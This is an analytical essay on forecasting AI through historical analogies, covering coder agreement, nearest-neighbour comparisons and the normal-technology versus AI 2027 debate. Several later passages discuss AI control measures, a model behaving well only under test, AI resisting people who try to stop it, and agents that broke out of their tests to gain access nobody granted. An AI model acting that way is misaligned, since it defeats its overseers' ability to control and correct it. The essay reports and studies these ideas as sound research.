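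V-Dem faces the same problem with countries. Its experts gave many northern European states constant, high scores for every year since the Second World War. Counting each year as a separate test would make the experts look remarkably reliable. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, therefore treat any stretch of years in which no expert changes a rating as one observation. They think this is probably too cautious, but prefer to err that way. The online text *Inter-Coder Agreement* warns that alpha can be similarly inflated when coders agree on only a few categories and use them very often.

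A forecaster therefore needs to see alpha calculated without the anchors, alongside every code that AI received, because an average can hide disagreement between coders. If five coders give AI 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4, the mean is 2.4 and the median is 2, but only one coder gave a score close to either.

Disagreements like this can persist however much coders are trained. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three expert raters took part in safety testing of AI for mental health. Their reliability was poor on every factor, and they disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes. When one rater scored high, others systematically scored low, because they held different views of what AI should do in that setting. Coders who differ over whether AI could escape human control may disagree for a similar reason, and in that case a better-worded rule won't make them agree.

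### Same belief, different score

Other disagreements come only from how people use the scale. V-Dem's experts rate many questions from 0 to 4, with a written description for each score. On freedom from political killings, for example, a 2 means that governments "somewhat" respect it and a 3 means that they "mostly" do. As Pemstein and colleagues put it, one rater's "somewhat" may be another's "mostly". So two coders can give different scores despite holding the same belief, or the same score despite holding different ones.

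V-Dem's statistical model assumes that each case has a true value on a continuous scale that nobody can observe directly. Each rater perceives it with some error:

perceived value = true value + rater's error

The coder then gives the case a 3 if the perceived value lies between their own thresholds for a 3 and a 4. Suppose two coders both perceive AI's value as 2.4. If the strict coder's threshold for a 3 is 2.6 and the lenient coder's is 2.2, the strict coder gives a 2 and the lenient coder gives a 3. The model estimates each coder's thresholds and typical error from the pattern of ratings and uses them to adjust the scores.

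The model can estimate thresholds only if different raters score some of the same cases. Most V-Dem experts know only one country well, so since 2015 the project has also given them anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases that anyone can rate. Raters all have the same information about an imaginary case, so differences in their ratings mostly reflect differences in how they use the scale.

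For destructive ceiling, vignettes would be most useful for testing how coders interpret the word "plausible". One might describe a disease agent that could kill 20 million people. Nobody has made it, and making it would require two laboratory steps that have never worked. If Coder A gives it a 0 and Coder B gives it a 3, much of their disagreement about AI probably comes from how much speculation each will accept. If both give it a 3, their disagreement is about AI itself, and the forecaster should look at their evidence.

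Five coders scoring six technologies would produce too little data for V-Dem's full model, which draws on thousands of experts. The model would have to estimate four thresholds for each coder from only six codes per attribute. Comparing the vignette scores by eye would be more realistic. Vignettes can also fail, and V-Dem rewrites those that experts rank in inconsistent orders.

The adjustment may be small. De la Cerda, Leslie and colleagues used vignettes to compare how experts in Europe, Latin America and several other countries place political parties on the economic left–right scale. They found small but real differences in how experts use the scale. But political scientists have had a long time to settle what "left" means, and people who score AI have no comparable convention about what is plausible.

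A constant gap between two coders' scores does no harm to a nearest-neighbour comparison if the coding is organised well. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) had two AI models, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, score the same 3,666 work tasks for how far AI could help with them. Sonnet's scores were 8.6 points higher on average, and the gap was about the same at the top and bottom of the scale. Removing the average gap raised alpha from 0.65 to 0.71.

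A coder who scores every technology one point too high still gets the right distances between them. But if that coder scores only AI, and a stricter colleague scores electricity, the extra point distorts the distance between AI and electricity. This could easily happen if a computer scientist scored AI while historians scored the rest. V-Dem addresses this problem partly by asking some experts to code a second country, and about 600 have done so. Here there are only six technologies, so every coder can score all of them.

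### The Technological Richter Scale

Nobody seems to have published a study in which several experts code both AI and past technologies on the same attributes, with a statistic showing how closely the experts agree. Vaynman and Volpe's codebook has the written rules that such a study would need for coding dual use. The closest evidence on AI comes from LEAP, whose panellists rate AI's overall impact on the Technological Richter Scale.

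The statistician and writer Nate Silver proposed the scale in his book *On the Edge*. Like the scale for earthquakes, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level stands for about ten times the impact of the one below. LEAP uses levels 5 to 10 and asks for the probability that AI will be at each level by the end of 2040. These are the average answers from April and May 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports them, with the first row worked out by subtraction:

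| Level | Meaning | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Technology of the month, year or decade | Windscreen wipers, video recorders, credit cards | 30 percent | 34.5 percent |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35 percent | 34 percent |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel | 24 percent | 23 percent |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans | 11 percent | 8.5 percent |

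The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier. Among people who took part both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's mean barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 74 percent stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15 percent raised it by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely grew from 38 to 53 percent.

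These figures measure whether each person's forecast stayed within one point, whereas reliability is about whether different people give the same code. They are therefore weaker evidence of a settled view that AI resembles electricity than they may appear. One point is also a large change on this scale. Someone who moved from 8 (electricity) to 9 (agriculture) still counts among the 74 percent. Nor is stability clearly a virtue here, because AI improved a great deal in those nine months and a good forecaster may have had reason to move.

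The averages also don't show how far panellists disagree. Suppose everyone on one panel gives level 7 and level 9 an even chance, while on another panel half the members are certain of level 7 and half are certain of level 9. Both panels average 50 percent for each level, but only the first panel's members agree with each other. Across the LEAP questions that let experts give their uncertainty as a range, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51 percent of the variation to disagreement between experts and 49 percent to each expert's own uncertainty.

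The scale's largest drawback for comparing precedents is that it combines every attribute into a single number. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Silver puts electricity and the internet at 8 and nuclear weapons at 9. He admits that nuclear weapons are an odd case, and ranks them so high because they were the first invention that could have destroyed humanity. Electricity, by contrast, ranks high because of its generality. Two panellists who both put AI at 9 might therefore have different precedents in mind, one thinking of how widely AI could be used and the other of how much it could destroy.

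LEAP's panellists don't rate the past technologies either, so there is no way to calculate an alpha across cases. Some of Silver's own ratings are open to dispute. He puts the blockchain in the 7s with credit cards, but Mowshowitz thinks it deserves a low 6 at best. LEAP's organisers say the rating question "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective", so nobody will score the answers against an outcome. The panel's catastrophe forecasts concern a more definite event, but they are probabilities of harm, not codes for a ceiling.

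### Ratings of dread and familiarity

Psychologists have had people rate many technologies on the same attributes since the 1970s. In the classic studies by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues, volunteers rated hazards on questions such as how fatal the consequences are, how much control people have and how well science understands the risk. The researchers grouped ratings that rose and fell together and found two main dimensions. One is dread, which covers catastrophic and deadly risks. People dread nuclear weapons but not household electricity. The other is how unfamiliar a risk is to the public and to scientists.

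Researchers have since extended this work to more than a thousand sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. Its design is closer to a codebook test than LEAP's is, because many people rate old and new technologies on the same scales.

But it measures how people feel about a technology, which can differ widely from what the technology could do. A coder who used dread as a stand-in for destructive ceiling would be scoring fear, and fear of AI may come more from films than from evidence. The classic studies also averaged the ratings for each hazard before looking for patterns, which removes the disagreement between people that a reliability test is meant to find. The two dimensions are not fixed either. In American surveys about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines for each, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension for two of the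 four risks.

These ratings are still useful for one kind of forecast, which is how quickly governments will regulate AI. People are likely to demand strict rules for a technology they dread and find unfamiliar, however much harm it could really do. A forecaster could reasonably find the technology whose dread and familiarity ratings are closest to AI's, then check how quickly governments regulated it.

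### Why agreement is not accuracy

Coders can agree and all be wrong. The easiest way to get a high alpha for destructive ceiling would be to score each technology by the deaths it has caused so far. Coders would only have to look up the numbers, and they would all score electricity as more destructive than nuclear weapons. But those scores would measure the harm each technology has already done, not the most it could do.

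Agreement also means less when coders share their sources. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet come from the same company, so some of their agreement may reflect similar training. Human coders may likewise agree because they have all read the same few histories of the atomic bomb. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that the historical record may be biased, and a second coder who relies on the same record can't correct for that bias.

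Groups of forecasters can agree without being right. In spring 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's result for the Mythos preview was already within that range before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. The agreement between the groups was no reason to think that progress would stop there.

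Experts can disagree without all being wrong. In 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81 percent, another quarter gave 30 percent or less, and the median was 60 percent. Whatever happens, one of these groups will have been closer to the truth than the median. A forecaster who sees only the median won't know that either group exists.

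Coders could test their accuracy by scoring past technologies. They might score the internet using only documents from before 1995, then compare the results with the scores it gets today. They can't fully forget what happened later, so the test would probably overstate their accuracy. But if they still scored the internet far too low on diffusion, or electricity far too high on destructive ceiling, a forecaster would have good reason to widen the ranges for AI, even if the coders agreed closely.

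## Testing how the closest historical cases change with the scores

Disagreement between coders matters to a forecaster only if it changes which precedent ranks closest to AI, or how close it is. The forecaster can check this by changing the codes and redoing the calculation.

### The RAND table by hand

Vermeer's table is small enough to work on paper. Count a yes as 1, a no as 0 and the internet's "decreasing over time" for barriers to entry as 0.5. The distance between AI and a past technology is the sum of the differences across the four rows. If AI is risky, dual-use, cheap to develop and dependent on hardware that governments can control, its distance from the internet is:

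1 (risk) + 0 (dual use) + 0.5 (barriers) + 0 (physical assets) = 1.5

For an AI that is risky and dual-use, only the barriers and the physical assets remain open:

| AI's barriers | AI's physical assets | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Controllable | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | Nuclear technology |
| Low | Not controllable | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2 | Encryption |
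| Low | Controllable | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Three-way tie |
| High | Not controllable | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 3 | Nuclear technology and encryption tie |

Changing both codes makes AI an exact match with encryption instead of nuclear technology, and efforts to control those two technologies have had very different results. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. American export rules on encryption largely collapsed within a few years of a 1996 National Academies report that criticized them.

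The three-way tie depends on the disputed "No" for genetic engineering on dual use. If a coder changes it to "Yes", genetic engineering exactly matches AI that is cheap to develop but runs on controllable hardware. Efforts to control genetic engineering have had mixed results. Researchers everywhere observed a voluntary pause on some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, and other researchers who knew about the work had not stopped it.

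Recoding genetic engineering does not break the tie between nuclear technology and encryption. A forecaster who gets this tie has to report two opposite precedents, because no technology in the table has a history halfway between them.

The closest case is also not always one that governments should copy. For dangerous AI that people can build on ordinary computers, the closest case by score is encryption, which Vermeer treats as a warning. A forecaster wants to know what is likely to happen if governments behave as they did before, while Vermeer is advising them to behave differently.

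### Distances on six attributes

The 0-to-4 codes allow the same calculation with more detail. AI's low code on each attribute is the bottom of its range, and its high code is the top.

| Technology | Generality | Diffusion | Capital intensity | Dual use | Autonomy | Destructive ceiling | Distance from AI's low codes | Distance from AI's high codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
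| Internet | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Genetic engineering | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Encryption | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| AI, low codes | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | | |
| AI, high codes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | | |

At AI's low scores, genetic engineering and encryption tie as the closest cases. At its high scores, the internet is closest, but it is twice as far from AI as those two were at the low scores. Raising every score brings AI only one point closer to nuclear weapons, because AI gains seven points of similarity on capital intensity and destructive ceiling but loses six on the other four attributes.

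For AI as it is in late 2026, a coder might choose 3 for generality, 3 for diffusion, 4 for dual use, 2 for autonomy and 1 for destructive ceiling. The internet is then the closest case, whichever cost the coder uses to score capital intensity. It is two points away if capital intensity is 2, and four points away if capital intensity is 0 or 4.

### Nuclear weapons never come out closest

No combination of codes within AI's ranges makes nuclear weapons its nearest neighbour, because genetic engineering is always at least four points closer. Scoring nuclear technology as a whole, with a 1 for generality and a 2 for dual use, narrows that gap by three points, but genetic engineering is still closer. The RAND table can match AI with nuclear technology because it has no rows for generality or diffusion, which together separate AI from nuclear weapons by at least five points.

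Someone worried about national security could object that six equal weights are themselves a judgement, and that destructive ceiling should count for more. Suppose it counts *w* times as much as each of the other attributes. At AI's high codes, the distances are:

nuclear weapons: 15 + 0 × *w* = 15

genetic engineering: 10 + 1 × *w*

Nuclear weapons become the closest case only if *w* is greater than 5, which gives destructive ceiling more than half of the total weight. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), in its discussion of rankings based on voting, warns against giving any indicator more than half the weight, because that indicator then becomes a "dictator". If a forecaster still decides that destructive ceiling deserves that much weight, the other five scores hardly matter, and it would be more honest to compare technologies on destructive ceiling alone.

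Weighting the attributes equally can also produce odd matches. If AI is scored as spreading slowly but keeps its high scores on the other attributes, its closest historical case is electricity, even though AI scores 4 on destructive ceiling and electricity scores 0.

### Changing one code at a time

The simplest test moves one code from one end of AI's range to the other and leaves the rest alone.

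| Code changed | Closest case, starting from AI's low codes | Closest case, starting from AI's high codes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Genetic engineering and encryption tie | Internet |
| Generality | No change | No change |
| Diffusion | Internet | Electricity |
| Capital intensity | Electricity and internet tie | No change |
| Dual use | Encryption | No change |
| Autonomy | No change | No change |
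| Destructive ceiling | Genetic engineering | No change |

Diffusion changes the answer from both starting points, while generality and autonomy change it from neither.

The effect of changing the destructive ceiling score depends on the starting codes. Raising it from the low codes makes genetic engineering the only match, but lowering it from the high codes changes nothing. A forecaster who tried only the high codes would therefore conclude that AI's destructive ceiling doesn't affect the match.

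This is a known weakness of changing one input at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) explains it with a cube. Always starting from the centre and changing only one input can reach the cube's faces but never its corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. Every point reached this way lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube in three dimensions, but only about 8 percent in six dimensions and 0.25 percent in ten. The table above covers 14 of the 432 possible combinations of AI's codes.

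### Drawing codes at random

A better test varies all the codes together:

1. For each attribute, collect the codes that the coders gave AI.
2. Draw one code at random for each attribute.
3. Calculate the distances and record the closest case, including any ties.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report how often each case came out closest.

Decision analysts call the resulting share a rank acceptability index. *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) defines it as the probability that an option takes a given rank. The index is a probability only if the draws reflect what the forecaster believes. If the draws come from ranges that coders merely find defensible, it is the share of defensible scorings that give the option that rank.

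Six whole-number codes have few enough combinations to list them all, so random draws are unnecessary. The list below uses every whole number in the range for each attribute except capital intensity, which takes only 0, 2 and 4 because those are the three costs that matter for AI. Each combination counts equally.

| Closest case | Combinations out of 432 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 213 | 49 percent |
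| Genetic engineering alone | 147 | 34 percent |
| Electricity and internet tie | 36 | 8 percent |
| Electricity alone | 18 | 4 percent |
| Genetic engineering and encryption tie | 12 | 3 percent |
| Encryption alone | 6 | 1 percent |
| Nuclear weapons | 0 | 0 percent |

Encryption was joint closest at AI's low codes, but it turns out to need an unusual combination. Fixing one code at a time within the full list shows what decides between the two leading cases:

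| Code held fixed | Internet alone | Genetic engineering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion 2 | 6 percent | 56 percent |
| Diffusion 3 | 50 percent | 38 percent |
| Diffusion 4 | 92 percent | 8 percent |
| Destructive ceiling 1 | 67 percent | 0 percent |
| Destructive ceiling 2 | 58 percent | 19 percent |
| Destructive ceiling 3 or 4 | 36 percent | 58 percent |

Diffusion has the most effect on which historical case is closest, and destructive ceiling clearly matters too. If AI's ceiling is 3 or 4 and anyone can afford to run it, genetic engineering is the closest case in 83 percent of combinations. In the corrected RAND table, genetic engineering is also the closest case for AI that is risky and cheap but runs on controllable hardware.

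Counting every combination of codes equally includes some that describe no real system. If the codes come from real coders, a forecaster can avoid many of these combinations by drawing one coder at random and using all of that coder's codes, instead of drawing each code separately. The OECD handbook does something similar with weights from 20 experts, drawing one expert at random in each run and applying all of that expert's weights.

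The handbook also varies the formula, which can change the ranking. With the same data on 23 countries' technological achievement and equal weights, South Korea ranks fifth if the scores are added and sixteenth if they are multiplied. The tie at AI's low codes also depends on the formula. Squaring the differences before adding them makes encryption the closest case. Dividing each difference by the spread of the past technologies' codes on that attribute makes genetic engineering the closest.

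The past technologies' codes are uncertain too. If a coder gives the internet a 2 for dual use, it is as close to AI as electricity is when AI gets its high codes. The draws need to vary these codes by whole points. *Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020) varies each option's scores by up to 10 percent, which would work poorly here because nuclear weapons score 0 on four attributes and those scores would never change.

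### How the forecast moves

A forecaster estimating when AI will be in routine use has to remove diffusion from the comparison first, because the diffusion score already assumes an answer. The internet is then the closest case if AI is given its low scores, and it ties with electricity if AI is given its high scores.

The table applies each precedent's timeline to AI, starting from ChatGPT's release in 2022. A technology counts as having caused a catastrophe if it has killed more than 100,000 people in one event, with Hiroshima and Nagasaki counted together.

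| Closest case | Time to routine use | Date for AI | More than 100,000 deaths in one event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | About 10 years | 2032 | No |
| Electricity | About 38 years | 2060 | No |
| Genetic engineering | 20 to 40 years | 2042 to 2062 | No |
| Encryption | 20 to 40 years | 2042 to 2062 | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Only ten states in about 80 years | After 2100, if ever | Yes |

Without diffusion, the internet is the closest case in half of the combinations, genetic engineering in three eighths, and electricity and the internet tie in the remaining eighth. Using electricity instead of the internet as the precedent delays the date by 28 years. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance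 that it comes by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Those dates are 26 years apart, which is close to the 28-year delay, though the milestone is different.

The catastrophe forecast hardly moves at all. Freitas-Groff's formula gives 25 percent after one harmless precedent. Extended to count harmful precedents too, it becomes:

estimated chance = (harmful precedents + 0.5) / (all precedents + 1)

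One harmful precedent therefore gives an estimate of 1.5 / 2, or 75 percent. Nuclear weapons are the only harmful case in the table and are never the closest case to AI, so the estimate stays at 25 percent for all 432 combinations of scores, whether AI's destructive ceiling is 1 or 4. If harm is defined as killing a tenth of humanity, nuclear weapons also count as a harmless precedent so far.

Forecasters can therefore use the nearest neighbour to help predict adoption, but to predict catastrophe they need a larger reference class or a direct argument about what AI could do.

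There is some evidence that matching cases carefully improves forecasts. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) had experts list past cases, rate their similarity to a new case and match their outcomes to its possible outcomes. For decisions in eight conflicts, 46 percent of these forecasts were right, compared with 32 percent for experts who didn't use the procedure. Accuracy was 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Predicting decisions in particular disputes is a much narrower task than dating the spread of a technology, but the result still supports using more than one precedent.

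### When no case is close

Some historical case will always be the closest, even if it is a poor match. King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, offer a test for this problem in political science. They ask what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996, and find almost no real countries similar enough to help. For Poland becoming an autocracy in 1990, about a quarter of their data is reasonably close. They also prove that the farther a question is from the data, the more the answers from two models that fit the data equally well can differ.

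Under their rule of thumb, a past case is near if its distance from AI is less than roughly the average distance between past cases. The average distance between the five technologies is 10 points. With AI's high codes, the internet is 8 points away, so it passes. But nuclear weapons are so unlike the other four technologies that they raise the average. Without them, the average is 6.7 points, and no case passes.

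King and Zeng's own formula divides each difference by the range of the past codes on that attribute, then averages the results. The past technologies score only 0 or 1 on autonomy, so a gap of two points there counts as twice the whole range. At AI's high codes, the internet's distance is:

(0.25 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 2 + 0.75) / 6 ≈ 0.58

By this formula, the average distance between past technologies is 0.49, and no past technology is closer to AI than that. If AI's autonomy score falls from 3 to 2, the internet's distance from AI drops to 0.42, which is below the average. The autonomy score therefore can't change which precedent is closest in the simple sum, but it can affect whether that precedent is close enough to deserve much trust. With the late-2026 codes, the internet's distance is well below the average.

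A stricter test is whether AI's codes could be a weighted average of the past technologies' codes. AI fails whenever its autonomy code is above 1, because every past technology has a 0 or 1 for autonomy. It also fails with its low codes, which include a 0 for capital intensity. Only encryption has a 0 there, so mixing in any other technology would give a higher score, and encryption alone doesn't match AI's other codes. With five cases and six attributes, almost any set of codes would fail this test, so the distance rule is more useful.

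### What a forecaster should publish

A single nearest neighbour hides most of what these tests reveal. A forecaster using the codes above could publish this instead:

| What to publish | Result for AI |
|---|---|
| Ranges | Every code for AI, with its date, the model it describes and the coder's evidence |
| Closest cases | Internet alone in 49 percent of combinations, genetic engineering alone in 34 percent |
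| Ties | 11 percent of combinations, mostly between electricity and the internet |
| Deciding codes | Diffusion first, then destructive ceiling |
| Forecasts | Routine use around 2032 from the internet, 2042 to 2062 from genetic engineering and 2060 from electricity |
| Warning | No past case is close if AI reaches its high codes, including a 3 for autonomy |

The forecaster also needs to publish the past technologies' codes, the weights and the distance formula, so that a critic can change any of them and rerun the comparison. Ties should stay in the results, because breaking one with a different formula ranks one case above another without evidence for it.

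Stating what would overturn the result also helps. *Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* reports that its preferred option ranks first unless cost gets more weight than four other criteria combined. An equivalent statement for AI is that nuclear weapons are not the closest case unless destructive ceiling gets more than half of the weight. A reader who thinks it deserves that much weight then knows where they disagree with the forecaster.

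## The normal-technology and transformative-AI views as rival sets of scores

People who argue about AI's future usually assume a particular score for each attribute rather than a range, mostly without writing the scores down, and then argue about the forecasts that follow. Two of the best-known sets of scores appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025: *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had published a third set that spring, about security between states.

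### The case that AI is normal

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that a more capable model brings benefits or harms only once people use it, and that companies, regulators and users have a chance to intervene at each step from capability to impact, even if AI has begun to improve itself.

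Proponents of the normal-technology view still expect a great deal of change. In the long run, AI could take over most cognitive tasks, as machines took over most physical ones, and more people would spend their working day specifying tasks and supervising AI. But the pace would be similar to that of past technologies. *AGI is not a milestone* points out that annual growth averaged under 3 percent during the Industrial Revolution, which was remarkable because it lasted for decades.

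Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. Organisations can audit a system, monitor it, give it only the access it needs and install circuit breakers that stop it at a set limit. In response to the fear that AI will follow a badly worded goal to disaster, they say that nobody gives important decisions to an untested system. If a robot tried to steal paperclips because it had been told to fetch them quickly, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they let it run anything important.

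A system that behaved well only during tests could get past this filter. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and note that developers can examine a model's internals. This is the weakest part of their case. METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence in October 2026 and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

### The case that it is not

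*AI 2027* forecasts that AI will transform the world within a decade, possibly with nanofactories and swarms of solar collectors around the Sun. In its forecast, progress is continuous but speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes six theses, and each one concerns a code or its date:

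- Advanced AI will spread slowly (diffusion).
- AI progress has strict speed limits (the date of every capability code).
- Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible (generality and autonomy).
- Control is enough without alignment (destructive ceiling).
- "Speculative" risks form a separate class that deserves less attention (destructive ceiling).
- People shouldn't prepare for risks that are not yet immediate (the year to score).

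Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, although AI is general-purpose, and worry about which states and groups have it. They want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces. In their account, the threat of sabotage, from covert hacking to strikes on data centres, deters bids for AI dominance. This works only if the most capable AI needs large buildings that rivals can find.

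### Six codes for each view

None of these writers used a 0-to-4 scale. In the table, "stated" means the code follows closely from something they wrote, and "inferred" means it takes more interpretation.

| View | Generality | Diffusion | Capital intensity | Dual use | Autonomy | Destructive ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | 4, stated | 2, stated | 2, inferred | 4, inferred | 2, inferred | 1, inferred |
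| *AI 2027*, after AI automates AI research | 4+, stated | 4, stated | 4, inferred | 4, inferred | 4, stated | 4+, stated |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 4, stated | 4, inferred | 4, inferred | 4, stated | 3, inferred | 4, stated |

In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, AI scores a 2 for capital intensity because they write that even a high training cost is insignificant to a state or a well-funded organisation, and that this barrier keeps falling. The 4 for dual use is uncertain because they leave military AI out of their analysis. The 2 for autonomy reflects a future in which people limit AI's tasks and access but don't approve every action.

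The 1 for destructive ceiling depends on how they treat biological weapons. They accept that the risk is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models, but they regard bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already online. This is close to the rule of scoring only the harm that AI adds, and it gives AI the same 1 as the internet. A coder who expects AI to design more dangerous pathogens than people can would reject that 1 but could still accept the rule.

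The distances from the past technologies, treating a 4+ as a 4, are as follows:

| View | Electricity | Internet | Genetic engineering | Encryption | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| *AI 2027* | 11 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 15 |

Narayanan and Kapoor's codes place AI close to electricity and the internet, the two precedents they name at the start of their essay. This result is partly circular, because they took some of the codes from those precedents. On the *AI 2027* codes, the nearest technology to AI is the internet, at a distance of 0.75 by King and Zeng's formula. The same distance is 0.29 on the normal-technology codes, and past technologies are 0.49 apart on average. A forecaster who accepts the *AI 2027* codes therefore has no good precedent among these five technologies, which fits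 the view in *AI 2027* that strong AI will matter more than any earlier technology.

The precedent that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer, nuclear weapons, is tied for last in similarity to AI. Their codes for AI match its high codes, and with those codes nuclear weapons come closest only if destructive ceiling counts more than five times as much as each other attribute. Genetic engineering becomes the closest case once the ceiling counts more than 2.5 times as much, because at a weight of *w* the internet is 5 + 3*w* points away and genetic engineering is 10 + *w*. Their biological comparison is therefore much easier to defend than their nuclear one.

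### From codes to conclusions

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of "decades" depends on their argument about how slowly organisations change and on when they start counting, not on AI's match with electricity. Without the diffusion code, which a forecast of adoption can't use, their codes put AI two points from the internet and four from electricity. They say the internet took several decades to spread, but it took only about ten years counting from its privatisation.

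Narayanan and Kapoor don't use precedents to assess the risk of an AI catastrophe. They see "no useful reference class" for it and no precise model of it, so they regard published probabilities as personal judgement. They also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or not, and more measurements settled the matter. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects events that nobody can foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor think the uncertainty about catastrophic misalignment is like that about the asteroid, because research might show that the true risk is zero. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats the uncertainty about AI as closer to that about nuclear war.

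It is consistent to trust precedents about adoption and reject them about catastrophe, because the evidence differs. Economists have dated the spread of dozens of technologies in more than a hundred countries, while nobody has a record of past superintelligences. Still, calling the risk of catastrophe "speculative" only means that it might be zero, which is no reason to think it is small.

*AI 2027* doesn't base its dates on adoption either. It estimates when AI will automate AI research and how fast progress will go afterwards. The catastrophe it describes follows from autonomy, because the controls that work on weaker systems could no longer restrain systems that are more capable than people and have aims nobody intended.

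Starting from the normal-technology codes and changing one at a time to the *AI 2027* value shows what each difference does to the match:

| Code changed | Closest case | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Electricity and internet tie | 4 |
| Diffusion, from 2 to 4 | Internet | 2 |
| Capital intensity, from 2 to 4 | Electricity | 4 |
| Autonomy, from 2 to 4 | Electricity and internet tie | 6 |
| Destructive ceiling, from 1 to 4 | Genetic engineering | 6 |

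The two views score capital differently mainly because one uses the cost of matching the frontier and the other uses the cost of reaching it first. Their different scores for diffusion and destructive ceiling change which historical technology is the closest match. Autonomy doesn't change the match, but it probably matters most, because *AI 2027* predicts that it will raise the other two. An AI that can do a researcher's job can improve itself, take over the work of getting itself adopted, and resist people who try to stop it.

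Narayanan and Kapoor reject that link by separating capability, which is what a system can do in a test, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. *AGI is not a milestone* applies the distinction to Dario Amodei's definition of "powerful AI". Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments depend on access that people choose to give. In their view, models can therefore improve without a higher autonomy code. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 complicate this argument because they gained access that nobody had chosen to give them.

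### Before and after AI automates AI research

In July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. This attempt led to the joint statement that Asterisk published that November.

The signatories all regard AI before strong AGI (AI as capable as top humans) as a normal technology. During that period, they expect industries to hand tasks over to AI gradually and workers who lose one task to move to another. They also expect AI to speed up research only moderately, because automating one part of the work leaves another part holding it back. The *AI 2027* signatories would therefore accept scores close to the normal-technology ones for the AI of 2025, though they add that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

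The two sides disagree about how strong AGI could arise. *AI 2027* holds that companies could build it largely by automating their own research. Those who signed the statement for *AI 2027* had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it would require slow feedback from the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI arrives and spreads within a decade.

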